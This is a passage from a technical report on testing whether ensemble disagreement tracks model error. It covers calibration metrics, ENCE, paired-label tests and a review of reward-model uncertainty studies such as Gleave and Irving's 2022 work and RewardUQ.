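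Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, offer a more testable defence. They retrain networks on randomly reweighted versions of the dataset, a form of the bootstrap, and prove that with enough data the resulting mutual information approaches the Bayesian value. They then split that estimate into a part due to reweighting the data and a part due to seeds, which is the only part a standard ensemble measures.

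| Task | Data part relative to seed part | Rank correlation of ensemble estimate with seed part |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet images | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Skin lesions | 0.66 | 0.95 |

The seed part was larger than the data part on all four tasks, and the standard ensemble tracked the seed part closely. The data part was relatively largest for skin lesions, which had only 900 training images. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles capture most of the epistemic uncertainty.

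That conclusion depends on the theorem applying to these networks, and Jain and Bates's own results give a reason to doubt that it does. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the truth and that the data determine its weights. If each reweighted dataset had a single best network and training found it, the seed would make no difference. The large seed part therefore suggests that the networks do not meet the theorem's assumptions, which Jain and Bates concede can look tenuous for deep networks. Reweighting also would not help in the two-region example, because every reweighted dataset would still contain only coin flips from input 0.

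Different seeds do sample the posterior in one limit. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, studies networks with one hidden layer. Swapping two hidden neurons, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. With unlimited data and a network of exactly the right size, the posterior is spread equally over all such rearrangements, and so are the members of a deep ensemble. If the network is larger than necessary, several neurons can also split one neuron's contribution in infinitely many ways, so the weights remain uncertain no matter how much data there is.

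In both cases the data have determined the function, so the members' predictions are identical. Differences between the members' weights are therefore not evidence of uncertainty about their predictions. The match with the posterior also doesn't help find errors, because it requires enough data to leave no epistemic uncertainty in the predictions.

*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* reports that, with finite data, adding members does not bring an ensemble closer to the true posterior, because each member settles near one local optimum. But it also reports that ensembling methods guaranteed in theory to converge to the posterior have not beaten ordinary ones in practice. A Bayesian justification is therefore not enough to recommend one ensemble over another, and developers still have to compare each ensemble's disagreement with its actual errors.

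## Tests that separate calibration from informative disagreement

An ensemble can have a calibrated average and disagreement of the right typical size, yet disagree most on cases where its errors are not largest. No single test covers all three properties. Ordinary labels are enough for the simpler tests, but the most informative ones need several labels per case or a separate measure of quality.

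### Is the average prediction calibrated?

The standard checks for probabilities are the reliability diagram and the ECE. Both use only the ensemble's average prediction, so they give the same result however the members disagree around that average. Interval coverage, the usual check for regressors, depends on disagreement, but only on average over all cases.

*Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) describes a model whose stated uncertainty is pure noise but whose intervals have perfect coverage. The true values are standard normal draws. For each case, the model predicts a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails) centred on 0. Its width is the absolute value of another standard normal draw, independent of the true value. The true value divided by this width follows a Cauchy distribution with width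 1, so the stated 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time, and intervals at every other level also have the correct coverage.

Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a stricter check for yes-or-no outcomes. It groups cases by all the members' outputs instead of just their mean, and requires the outcome's frequency f in each group to equal p̄. This catches an ensemble that is overconfident where its members disagree and underconfident where they agree, even if the two errors cancel in a reliability diagram. Hoarau compares the members' variance with their mean squared distance from f. For cases with identical outputs,

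average of (p_m − f)² = variance of p_m + (p̄ − f)²,

so the two quantities match exactly when p̄ = f.

The equation also shows that the test still checks only the average prediction. Ensembles A and B from the section on calibration both pass, even though B's members disagree only where the average is right. The test also needs a lot of data, because the number of possible groups can grow exponentially with the number of members.

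### Is the disagreement the right size overall?

In an ideal ensemble, the truth behaves like one more draw from the members' distribution. If that distribution has variance s², the truth's distance from its centre contributes s² to the squared error of the average prediction. The average of M members also misses the centre slightly, which adds s²/M. Over many cases, therefore,

mean squared error = ((M + 1) / M) × mean variance.

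The variance here is calculated with a divisor of M − 1. If the divisor is M, as in this report's earlier examples, the factor becomes (M + 1) / (M − 1), which is 1.5 instead of 1.2 for five members. With the M − 1 divisor, a five-member ensemble with a mean variance of 0.5 should have a mean squared error of 0.6. If the labels contain noise with a variance of 0.3, the squared distance from the labels should average 0.9.

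This test compares two averages, so it would give the same result if someone shuffled the disagreement values among the cases.

A rank histogram also tests the size of disagreement. For each case, the tester sorts the members' predictions and records where the truth falls among them. Five members give six possible positions, and with an ideal ensemble the truth falls in each equally often over many cases. A U shape means the truth falls outside the members' range too often, and a dome shape means it falls near the middle too often. The histogram is useless for yes-or-no labels, because a label of 0 or 1 always lies outside the range of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

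Weather centres rely heavily on both tests. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, show that an ensemble can pass both and still be unreliable. They require three conditions, all calculated over the whole set of cases:

- each member has the same mean as the truth;
- each member has the same variance as the truth;
- two members have the same covariance with each other as a member has with the truth.

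For the first test, the right side of the equation minus the left has an expected value of

variance excess − 2 × covariance excess − (mean bias)².

The variance excess is a member's variance minus the truth's. The covariance excess is the covariance between two members minus the covariance between a member and the truth. The two excesses can cancel.

In one of their simulations, the truth has a variance of 1 and each member has a variance of 4. The covariance is 3.3 between members and 1.8 between a member and the truth. The variance excess is 3 and the covariance excess is 1.5, so the variance excess minus twice the covariance excess is zero. Disagreement and squared error both average about 0.7, and the rank histogram is flat. But the members exaggerate departures from the long-run mean, so when they predict an extreme value, the truth tends to fall among the least extreme members. Multiplying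 the average prediction by 0.54 would cut its mean squared error from about 0.7 to about 0.02.

Dirkson and Buehner found a similar pattern in five-day temperature forecasts for the southeastern United States from Canada's 20-member weather ensemble. After they removed the mean bias, the forecasts passed the first test and had a roughly flat rank histogram, but still overstated the chance of unusually high temperatures.

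Acting on a failed test can also make an ensemble worse. In another of their examples, the members' standard deviation over all cases is twice that of the truth, and the correlations are right. If the ensemble is large, its mean variance is 0.4 and its mean squared error is 1, which looks like too little disagreement. The right correction is to halve every prediction, which brings both numbers down to 0.1. Adding random noise to the members until their variance reaches 1 would also satisfy both tests, but the mean squared error would stay at 1, ten times its value after halving.

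Dirkson and Buehner recommend checking the three conditions separately, using correlations instead of covariances in the third. This would expose the exaggerated predictions, but it wouldn't show whether the members disagree more on cases with larger errors, because all three conditions are averages over the whole test set.

### Is it the right size case by case?

Levi and colleagues sort the cases by predicted standard deviation and divide them into equal bins. In each bin, they compare the root mean predicted variance (RMV) with the root mean squared error (RMSE). Their summary is the expected normalised calibration error:

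ENCE = average over bins of |RMV − RMSE| / RMV.

Suppose three bins have predicted variances of 1, 4 and 7, but each has a mean squared error of 4. The averages match, so the ensemble passes the overall test. The ENCE is 0.41, because the predicted variance rises from bin to bin while the error stays the same.

An ensemble with the same disagreement everywhere can have an ENCE of zero. Levi and colleagues therefore also report the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the predicted standard deviations divided by their mean. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* likewise examines whether disagreement varies enough to justify running an ensemble. A high coefficient is not good in itself, because disagreement that varied at random would also produce one.

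Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, points out that binning predictions by their uncertainty can also hide miscalibration. Dividing each error by its predicted standard deviation gives a z-score, and the squared z-scores should average 1. Pernot calls an uncertainty estimate consistent if this holds at every level of predicted uncertainty, and adaptive if it holds for every kind of input. An ensemble can be consistent without being adaptive if it overstates its uncertainty on one kind of input and understates it on another, and the two cancel out at each level of predicted uncertainty.

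Pernot examined a network's predictions of the energies of 13,885 molecules, with uncertainties that had already been recalibrated. The squared z-scores averaged 0.96, close to the target of 1. The average also stayed near 1 at most levels of uncertainty, but not for the 980 molecules with the largest stated uncertainties. But when Pernot sorted the molecules by mass, the uncertainties appeared too large for light molecules and slightly too small for heavy ones. A chemist working only with heavy molecules would therefore have been overconfident.

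Small ensembles need different targets, because a few members can agree closely by chance, which produces a very large z-score. With normal errors, the squared z-scores of an ideal M-member ensemble average (M − 1) / (M − 3), which is 2 for five members and infinite for three. Binning by a noisy variance also flattens the relationship between disagreement and error, so the expected slope for five members can be 0.56 instead of 1 (see the section on ideal ensembles). Pernot recommends at least 100 cases per bin, with confidence intervals from resampling.

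*A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) uses ENCE with 15 bins on networks that analyse pulse signals. It notes that even binned estimates are not perfectly local. A bin can still mix cases whose uncertainty is too high with others whose uncertainty is too low.

The tester must add the noise variance to the disagreement variance when measuring error against noisy labels, but not when measuring it against the true values. Suppose two bins have disagreement variances of 0.1 and 0.4, both correct, and the labels have a noise variance of 1. The squared errors against those labels will average about 1.1 and 1.4, so a tester who forgot the noise would conclude that the disagreement was 11 times too small in the first bin and 3.5 times too small in the second. If the noise differs between cases, the tester needs a noise estimate for each one.

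For yes-or-no labels, the correction defeats the purpose of the test. The members' average noise variance plus their disagreement always equals p̄(1 − p̄), so the total depends only on their average prediction, p̄. Comparing that total with squared error against single labels is therefore another calibration test, however the tester bins the cases.

### Does disagreement rank the errors?

Only the order of the cases matters when choosing which ones to label or send to a person. Suppose four cases have disagreements of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and errors of 0.05, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.3. Three common measures summarise the relationship between disagreement and error differently.

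The rank correlation compares the two orderings and is 0.8 here, because the middle two cases are out of order.

The AUROC measures how well disagreement separates large errors from the rest. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with a large error has more disagreement than a randomly chosen case without one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. If errors above 0.2 count as large, the AUROC here is 1. It doesn't reflect the order of the smaller errors, and it depends on the threshold.

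An error-retention curve shows how the mean error of the remaining cases changes as those with the most disagreement are dropped. Here the mean error falls from 0.15 to 0.1 after one case is dropped, stays at 0.1 after two, and reaches 0.05 after three. Of the three tests, this is the closest to how people use disagreement in practice. Heiss and colleagues use the equivalent for classifiers, a curve of accuracy against the share of cases left unanswered.

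None of these numbers means much without three controls.

**The ideal ensemble.** The ceiling from the earlier section is the correlation that an ideal ensemble would reach with the same number of members, variation in disagreement and kind of labels. The same simulation can also produce the highest achievable AUROC or the best achievable retention curve.

A single network's confidence may rank the errors as well as ensemble disagreement does, with a fraction of the compute. That confidence could be measured by p(1 − p) from one member for a preference model, or by a predicted noise variance for a regressor.

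Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, give a reason to use this baseline. They trained ensembles of ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, then compared disagreement on familiar test images with disagreement on images that came from other sources or had been corrupted. As many others had found, the members disagreed more on the unfamiliar images, but the individual networks were also less confident on them. Among images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar images, with differences that were either only a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

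The extra disagreement on unfamiliar images therefore added little information beyond the members' own confidence. This result wasn't inevitable, since Abe and colleagues show that exact Bayesian inference gives higher variance on unfamiliar data even after controlling for noise.

They also compared an ensemble of four small networks with one larger network of similar accuracy. Across images, the ensemble's improvement over a single small network had a correlation of 0.81 with the larger network's improvement, and 0.76 on a newly collected test set. Disagreement therefore seems to indicate where a larger network would do better, which fits Dern and colleagues' later result for random-feature models.

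Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement separates familiar from unfamiliar images at equal confidence. They didn't test whether it ranks errors within either group, and they had no true probabilities, so their result doesn't settle whether disagreement predicts model error. Later results from Heiss and colleagues, described below, suggest that giving disagreement a separate weight can improve an ensemble's confidence ranking. But in their experiments, using a single constant to adjust each member's confidence before averaging also improved one of the ranking measures. Testers should measure the single-model baseline for each new task rather than assume it will match the ensemble.

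**Shuffling.** Squared error against labels and disagreement between predicted probabilities both tend to be larger near 50%. To control for this, the tester groups cases with similar average predictions and randomly reassigns the disagreement values within each group. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the distribution of correlations expected if disagreement is related to error only through the average prediction. If the observed correlation is 0.35 and the shuffled ones are mostly between 0.31 and 0.37, there is no sign that disagreement adds information about error beyond the average prediction.

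*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) uses a similar test to check whether physicians know something that isn't in their patients' recorded data. It pairs patients whose data match and swaps the physicians' decisions about whether to admit them to hospital. In one run with 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data, swapping made the decisions worse in 42 pairs and better in only 2, which would be very unlikely if the physicians had no extra information.

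With single yes-or-no labels, however, shuffling can miss disagreement that is perfectly informative. Hoarau proves that if an ensemble passes the stricter calibration check, the members' spread carries no information about the label beyond what the average prediction already gives. Ensemble A passes that check, and its disagreement equals its model error on every case. Yet shuffling its disagreement would make no difference on average, because half the errors are overestimates and half are underestimates. A positive result from this test means that disagreement predicts the error's direction, which is a failure of calibration, but a negative result doesn't show whether disagreement predicts the error's size. Regressors with real-valued labels don't have this problem, because a large squared error is evidence of a large error in either direction.

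### Does disagreement track epistemic uncertainty?

For probabilities, answering this question requires some information about each case's true probability. The simplest way to get this is to generate the labels from known probabilities, as Gleave and Irving did with an oracle labeller. With real data, the tester can collect two independent labels for each case.

If Y₁ and Y₂ are two labels for a case with true probability q, then

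E[(Y₁ − p̄)(Y₂ − p̄)] = (q − p̄)².

The noise in the two labels is independent, so it averages out of the product and leaves the squared model error. In the three-group example, p̄ is 0.7 throughout. The product averages 0.04 in groups one and three, where q is 0.9 and 0.5, and zero in group two. For ensemble A, it averages 0.04 over high-disagreement cases and zero over low-disagreement cases. For ensemble B, these averages are reversed. A second label per case therefore distinguishes the two ensembles, which no number of cases with one label each could do.

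The estimate for any single case is almost all noise, so the test needs large bins. When p̄ is 0.5, each product is either 0.25 or −0.25. If the model errors in a bin are about 0.1, the product should average about 0.01. Estimating that average with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 2,500 cases with two labels each.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses the same product to correct an uncertainty estimate that may be wrong. The method divides the product by the model's variance estimate for each case, then calculates an upper confidence limit for the mean ratio. Multiplying the variance estimates by this limit gives valid intervals for the true probabilities, on average over new inputs. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the model or the true probabilities, apart from a small minimum for the variance estimate.

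They tested several methods on CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs. More than 50 people had labelled each photograph, so the share who chose each label was a good estimate of its true probability. In a harder version, they added extra classes and scrambled the central pixels of each image. Their table includes an eight-network ensemble, a network trained to predict pairs of labels, and Epinet, a method from Osband and colleagues. Epinet creates varied predictions by feeding a random input to a fixed prior network and a learned correction. The figures below are summed over classes.

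| Method | Claimed variance | Squared model error | Claimed variance, harder version | Squared model error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pair prediction | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |

The ensemble's average prediction was well calibrated on both versions, with a calibration error of 0.03 on each. Its squared model error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its disagreement did not change, so neither calibration nor disagreement indicated the larger error. Because these are averages, they show that the disagreement was too small, but not how well it ranked the images by error.

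In pair prediction, the model receives one label before it predicts the other. Suppose a model gives a coin a 50% chance of heads. If it can identify the coin as fair, seeing one head should not change its prediction for the next toss. If the coin could equally well have a 90% or a 10% chance of heads, one head should raise the prediction to 82%. Multiplying the original probability by this change gives the variance of the true probability, 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, which is the variance of the contradictory pair's members in the background section. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model's pair predictions are calibrated, this variance is correct on average over the cases that the model treats alike.

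A tester can also score an ordinary ensemble on its joint prediction for two labels. The ensemble's probability that both people choose A is the average of p_m². The undecided pair gives each ordered combination of two labels a probability of 0.25, so its log loss is always 1.39. The contradictory pair gives probabilities of 0.41 to two choices of A, 0.41 to two choices of B and 0.09 to each order of a split. Its expected loss is 1.16 if the true probability is 90%, but 1.65 if it is 50%. Disagreement therefore improves the joint score where the average is wrong and worsens it where the average is right. The two ensembles would get the same score on single labels.

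The same idea applies to regression. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) measures epistemic uncertainty by the predicted correlation between two answers to the same input. It also proves that a model trained this way on one answer per input can estimate only the total uncertainty. Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty then requires assumptions about how the data are generated.

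Two labels per input reveal only the mean and variance of the true probabilities among similar cases. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, extend the test to k labels per input, called a k-snapshot. With more labels, the test can distinguish whether every true probability in a group differs slightly from the prediction, or most match it and a few are far from it. With unlimited labels, the test checks the model's whole reported distribution of true probabilities.

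All of these tests need labels that are independent given the input. Asking the same person twice violates this, because a personal preference affects both answers and looks like model error. The tests also cover only the inputs in the test set. In Young's two-region example, two labels at input 1 would show that the 50% prediction is wrong, with an average product of 0.16, but no number of labels at input 0 would reveal the error.

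Repeated labels also cannot reveal a bias that most raters share, such as a preference for long answers. Detecting such a bias requires an outside measure of quality, which could be an exact check of a mathematical answer, an expert's verdict or a stronger model's score.

When a test uses only one outside measure, noise in that measure looks exactly like error shared by all members. Suppose the measure equals true quality plus independent noise η with variance τ². A member whose score has an error of e_j then appears to have an error of e_j − η, with the same η for every member. If the average prediction's true error variance is 0.2 and τ² is 0.5, its apparent error variance is 0.7. The members' disagreement stays the same because it doesn't depend on the outside measure. A tester would wrongly conclude that the members share a large error that their disagreement doesn't reflect.

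Afrin and Shihab remove this artefact with a second measure. If ē is the error of the average prediction and the two measures have independent noise η₁ and η₂, then

E[(ē − η₁)(ē − η₂)] = Var(ē).

This is the two-label calculation with quality measures in place of labels. In their simulations, the true error variance was 0.625, and the two-measure estimate stayed within 0.002 of it at every noise level. The single-measure estimate was too high by about τ².

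Real quality measures may not be independent. If both favour long answers, that bias remains in the estimate. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining measures that work differently, such as an exact answer checker and a separate AI judge. When they compared two AI judges from different model families, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one judge was a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts. The method also needs a lot of data to give a guarantee. On the mathematics problems, 80 prompts gave an estimated variance of about 0.017 with a safety margin of 0.61, and Afrin and Shihab calculate that a useful margin would take about 100,000 pairs of responses.

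### What rescaling can and cannot repair

In a regression ensemble, multiplying every member's distance from the average prediction by a constant changes the size of the disagreement but not the average prediction. If the mean squared error is four times the value the overall test requires, doubling the standard deviations makes the ensemble pass. Levi and colleagues fit such a constant on held-out data and found that it worked as well as much more complex corrections. Rescaling also makes the ensemble pass the case-by-case test if the disagreement is too small by the same factor in every bin.

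Multiplying every standard deviation by the same positive constant doesn't change the order of the cases, so the rank correlation, AUROC and error-retention curve stay the same. The same is true of any other transformation that always turns more disagreement into a larger number. A constant fitted on one dataset may be wrong for another. Johnson and colleagues' ensemble would have needed standard deviations about 1.9 times as large on the ordinary photographs and 3.3 times as large on the harder version.

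JUCAL, the correction by Heiss and colleagues described in the section on calibration, has two constants. The first mainly adjusts aleatoric uncertainty, and the second, c₂, multiplies each member's distance from the mean logit. A grid search selects the pair with the lowest log loss on held-out labels.

This can change which cases the ensemble is most confident about. Suppose an ensemble has two members. Both give case X a logit of 1, but one gives case Y a logit of 0 and the other gives it 4. The average probability is 73% for X and 74% for Y, so the ensemble is slightly more confident about Y. With c₂ = 2, the logits for Y become −2 and 6, and its average probability falls to 56%. X stays at 73%, so the ensemble is now more confident about X. A single temperature applied to the average could not reverse their order.

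Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on six text-classification tasks, each with a full and a reduced training set, using ensembles of 5 or 50 fine-tuned language models. JUCAL reduced log loss by up to 15% and improved the ranking measures on most datasets, while applying a temperature to the average left those measures unchanged.

These gains are in the ranking by total uncertainty, which combines the members' own uncertainty with their disagreement. The ranking by logit disagreement alone does not change. JUCAL also learns from single labels, so it can only use disagreement that predicts overconfidence or underconfidence. For ensemble A, whose overestimates and underestimates cancel, fitting to the labels would not lead JUCAL to treat high-disagreement cases differently.

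### From test results to a diagnosis

The table lists the most likely explanation for common patterns of results in an ensemble whose average prediction is calibrated.

| Pattern of results | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Disagreement is too small overall but ranks errors about as well as the ideal ensemble | The scale is wrong, and one fitted constant can repair it |
| Disagreement is the right size overall, but error is the same in every disagreement bin | Disagreement does not indicate which cases are wrong, or too few members make it too noisy |
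| Error matches disagreement in every bin but not for every kind of input | Uncertainty is too high for some inputs and too low for others |
| The rank correlation is low, and so is the ideal ensemble's | The test cases are too similar, the labels too noisy or the members too few to judge the ensemble |
| Disagreement ranks errors well, but one model's confidence does equally well | The ensemble adds little to the ranking |
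| The rank correlation survives shuffling within groups that have similar average predictions | Disagreement adds little beyond the average prediction, unless single yes-or-no labels are hiding its value |
| Disagreement fails against single yes-or-no labels but predicts squared model error from paired labels | Disagreement is informative, and label noise was hiding it |
| Paired labels show large errors where the members agree | The members share errors, or their training seeds do not sample what is unknown |
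| Paired labels show small errors, but two independent quality measures show large ones | The raters have a bias that every member has learned |
| One quality measure shows a large shared error, but two independent measures do not | The apparent shared error is noise in the single measure |

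## Reward models: measurements of calibration and disagreement

Gleave and Irving first found in 2022 that an ensemble's average can be well calibrated while its disagreement only weakly predicts its errors. They tested both on the same family of reward models. Later studies have repeated the calibration test many times but have rarely compared disagreement with a known error, and most measure something close to it instead.

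### How the 2022 ensembles were built and calibrated

The data came from an earlier project in which people compared pairs of machine-written summaries. Gleave and Irving trained on 92,858 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and kept another 50,719 for testing. They used a further 2,284 comparisons between summaries of news articles as unfamiliar test data.

Every member began as a copy of one pretrained language model, a small version of DeepMind's Gopher. The experiments used three sizes of this model, with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters. At the start, the members differed only in their new final layers and their bootstrap weights, but training adjusted all the layers, so the members could end up differing in every layer.

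They checked calibration with reliability diagrams that used ten confidence bins. The points for the 417-million-parameter model lay close to the diagonal. Calibration improved with larger models and more training data. They did not report an ECE.

These well-calibrated models agreed with the human labels on only 61%, 62% and 65% of the Reddit test comparisons, in order of size. A calibrated model that is right 62% of the time has an average confidence of about 62%, so most of its predictions have low confidence. Calibration can't show how much of that uncertainty comes from noisy labels and how much from what the model hasn't learned, which is why the paper also examines disagreement.

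### Choosing comparisons to label

Their first test of disagreement was a practical one. The 417-million-parameter ensemble could obtain 4,096 human labels, one at a time. For each label, they drew 16 comparisons at random from the training set and let a rule pick one of them. They tried four rules:

- pick at random;
- pick the comparison whose predicted probability is closest to 50%;
- pick the comparison on which the members' probabilities have the largest variance;
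- pick a member at random, then the comparison for which that member predicts the highest reward (Thompson sampling).

Over five training seeds, no rule produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice did. The result was the same with 1,024 labels and on the news summaries.

Gleave and Irving attributed the failure of the 50% rule to the fact that it tends to select comparisons with a lot of label noise, which teach the model little. The variance rule was meant to avoid that problem, and a similar rule had helped in about three quarters of the simulated-robot and Atari tasks in an earlier study.

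The variance rule could have failed for several reasons. Disagreement might have been a poor guide to what the ensemble had yet to learn, or the rule might have made poor use of a good signal. Or the comparisons might all have been about equally informative, in which case no rule could have done better than choosing at random.

### The oracle labeller

To test the first possibility, they needed to compare disagreement with error directly, without a selection rule. They trained a reward model on the full set of human comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then drew artificial labels from those probabilities and trained new ensembles on part of the relabeled data.

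Because the true probability q was now known for every comparison, they could compute each ensemble's model error exactly, with no label noise in it. Their measure was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the average prediction p̄ and q. For a yes-or-no outcome, it can be written

KL = p̄ ln(p̄ / q) + (1 − p̄) ln((1 − p̄) / (1 − q)).

KL divergence is zero when the predicted and true probabilities match, and it grows as they move apart. It is 0.022 when the prediction is 70% and the true probability is 60%.

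They measured disagreement by the variance of the members' probabilities and computed its rank correlation with the KL divergence. The correlation was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, the highest value they found. Larger models had somewhat higher correlations. Bootstrap weights also seemed to help a little, but the difference was within the margin of error at every model size.

Gleave and Irving concluded that active learning failed largely because the uncertainty estimates were poor. The measurement supports this less firmly than it may seem. If disagreement and error are related like two correlated normal variables, with a rank correlation between 0.25 and 0.36, the comparison with the most disagreement out of 16 would typically fall between the 68th and 75th percentiles of error, compared with the 50th for a random pick. If the ensembles in the labelling experiment were about as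 good, the variance rule selected comparisons with larger errors than random selection would have, but accuracy still did not improve.

Label noise may have cancelled the advantage, since a single label on a pair that splits people 60 to 40 is barely more informative than a coin flip. The comparisons may also have been about equally informative. The paper suggests testing this by adding whichever comparison most improves accuracy on held-out data and measuring how far this ideal rule beats random selection, but it does not include that experiment.

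### How weak is a correlation of 0.36?

The paper squares the best correlation and reports that disagreement explains at most 13% of the variance in model error. This reading is loose, because the square of a rank correlation describes variance in the ranks of the errors, not in the errors themselves. More importantly, even an ideal ensemble would fall far short of 100%. If the logarithm of its spread had a standard deviation of 0.5 across cases, its rank correlation would be 0.46, which squares to 21%. If that standard deviation were 0.3, the correlation would be 0.30, below what Gleave and Irving observed.

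They did not compute such a ceiling or report how much the disagreement varied from one comparison to another. Without one of these, we can't tell whether 0.36 is close to the maximum or well below it. The oracle does rule out noise in the test labels as an explanation.

The improvement from 3 to 42 members is easier to interpret, because less noise in the variance is enough to account for all of it. The variance of three predictions is a very noisy estimate. In the ideal ensemble with a log-spread of 0.5, the correlation between variance and squared error is 0.30 with 3 members and 0.47 with 42, so the smaller ensemble's correlation is 64% of the larger one's. In the oracle experiment, the corresponding share was 69%.

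In the ideal ensemble, going from 42 members to an unlimited number raises the correlation only from 0.47 to 0.49. If the real ensembles behaved similarly, using thousands of members would barely raise the correlation. The paper, however, extrapolates from the trend and suggests that ensembles of thousands of models might be good enough.

There is also a reason to suspect that part of the 0.36 has nothing to do with what the ensemble knows. Both quantities depend on the average prediction. Let w = p̄(1 − p̄), let v be the variance of the members' score gaps, and let δ be the error in the average score gap. When v and δ are small,

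variance of probabilities ≈ w² × v,

KL ≈ w × δ² / 2.

Suppose v and the typical size of δ are the same on every comparison, so that disagreement between score gaps carries no information. The variance of the probabilities is still about eight times as large at 50% as at 90%, and the KL divergence is about three times as large. The variance and the KL divergence are then positively correlated only because w is largest at 50%.

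Shuffling the disagreement values among comparisons with similar average predictions would measure this effect, but the paper reports no such control. The effect may be small here, because a calibrated model that is right 65% of the time makes few extreme predictions, and w falls only from 0.25 to 0.23 as the predicted probability rises from 50% to 65%. The dependence would reverse if errors were equally large in probability rather than in score, because the KL divergence would then be higher near 0 and 1, where the variance is lower.

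The oracle was a reward model trained on the human data, probably from the same pretrained network as the members. If that network can't detect whether a number in a summary matches the source, neither the oracle nor the members will penalize wrong numbers, and the members' failure to do so won't count as error. The correlation between disagreement and error could therefore be lower than 0.36 if error were measured against real human preferences.

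### Shared pretraining or a narrow task?

Gleave and Irving conjectured that the members disagreed too little because they were all fine-tuned from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to what the pretrained model already represents, and they suspected that this also keeps the members alike. They recommended pretraining several language models, perhaps smaller ones.

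They did not test the conjecture, which would have required several pretrained models. The oracle experiment was also poorly suited to testing it, because an oracle from the same network would not reveal the blind spots that the members inherited. Eisenstein and colleagues later varied the pretraining seed and found the resulting ensembles more useful, though they mainly measured the quality of the selected responses.

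Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, offer a different explanation, that summarisation is a narrow task. They trained a reward model with three output heads on AlpacaFarm, a collection of varied instructions and questions, and suggest that such open-ended material produces more epistemic error. Their evidence is a set of calibration curves, and they never compared the heads' disagreement with error, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. They also describe the 2022 ensemble as linear heads on a shared network, although each member had its own fine-tuned copy of every layer.

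The hypothesis is still plausible, because a test set of similar cases lowers the correlation between disagreement and error that even an ideal ensemble can reach. Gleave and Irving also listed the narrow task as a limitation, but because they thought it might make random selection hard to beat.

If the task was too narrow, the same ensemble's disagreement should predict its errors better on a more varied test set. If shared pretraining was the cause, using members with different pretraining should help more than using a more varied test set.

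In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues ran an experiment close to the first of these. They fine-tuned two reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, changing only the random seed that set the order of the data. The labels came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and they treated its scores as the true quality of each response.

On ordinary responses, the correlation between the two reward models' disagreement and true quality was −0.05. It was −0.70 on responses from a language model trained to write text that the first reward model scored highly and the second scored poorly. The two reward models therefore disagreed strongly about unusual text despite their shared starting point.

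But a response's quality is different from the error in its score. The first model scored the adversarial responses about as highly as the ordinary ones, so lower quality meant a larger overestimate. Ordinary responses can be overrated or underrated. If disagreement were equally large in both cases, it would predict the size of the errors without correlating with quality, so the −0.05 correlation is not evidence that disagreement was uninformative on ordinary responses.

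The −0.70 correlation is also hard to interpret because the paper uses one symbol both for the absolute difference between the two scores and for the first score minus a multiple of the second. If the plots show the first score minus a multiple of the second, part of the correlation comes from the second model's ability to judge quality. The search also rewarded responses on which the two models differed, so it did not favor poor responses that both overrated.

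### What RewardUQ measured

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compares four ways of attaching uncertainty to a reward model.

| Method | Where the uncertainty comes from |
|---|---|
| Small heads | Standard deviation across 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model |
| Adapters | Standard deviation across 8 LoRA adapters inside one language model |
| Dropout | Standard deviation across 20 random dropout patterns in one fine-tuned model |
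| Bayesian linear head | An approximate posterior for the weights of a single linear head on a frozen model |

The researchers trained these models on three preference datasets, with about 62,000 to 273,000 examples each. The underlying language models had 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The researchers tested all the trained models on RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons in chat, safety and reasoning.

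All four methods were similarly well calibrated. For the two language models examined most closely, the ECE was below 0.1 and the error of the probability bounds was below 0.01. Some of this comes from how the training settings were chosen. The selection procedure discarded any settings with an ECE above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01 on validation data before ranking the rest. Calibration also failed in places, such as with the 32-billion-parameter model, where the bound error of the small heads rose sharply.

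The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings but fell behind the small heads on one of the three training sets. The choice of starting model had a larger effect than the choice of method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better with a model already trained as a reward model, on about 26 million comparisons, than with a general language model. Adapters and dropout depended less on the starting point because they also train the layers that represent the text.

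Each response gets an interval of r ± β × u, where r is the average score, u is the uncertainty and β is a constant (2 for the small heads and dropout). The upper bound on the probability that a person prefers response A to response B comes from the top of A's interval and the bottom of B's, and the lower bound comes from the bottom of A's and the top of B's.

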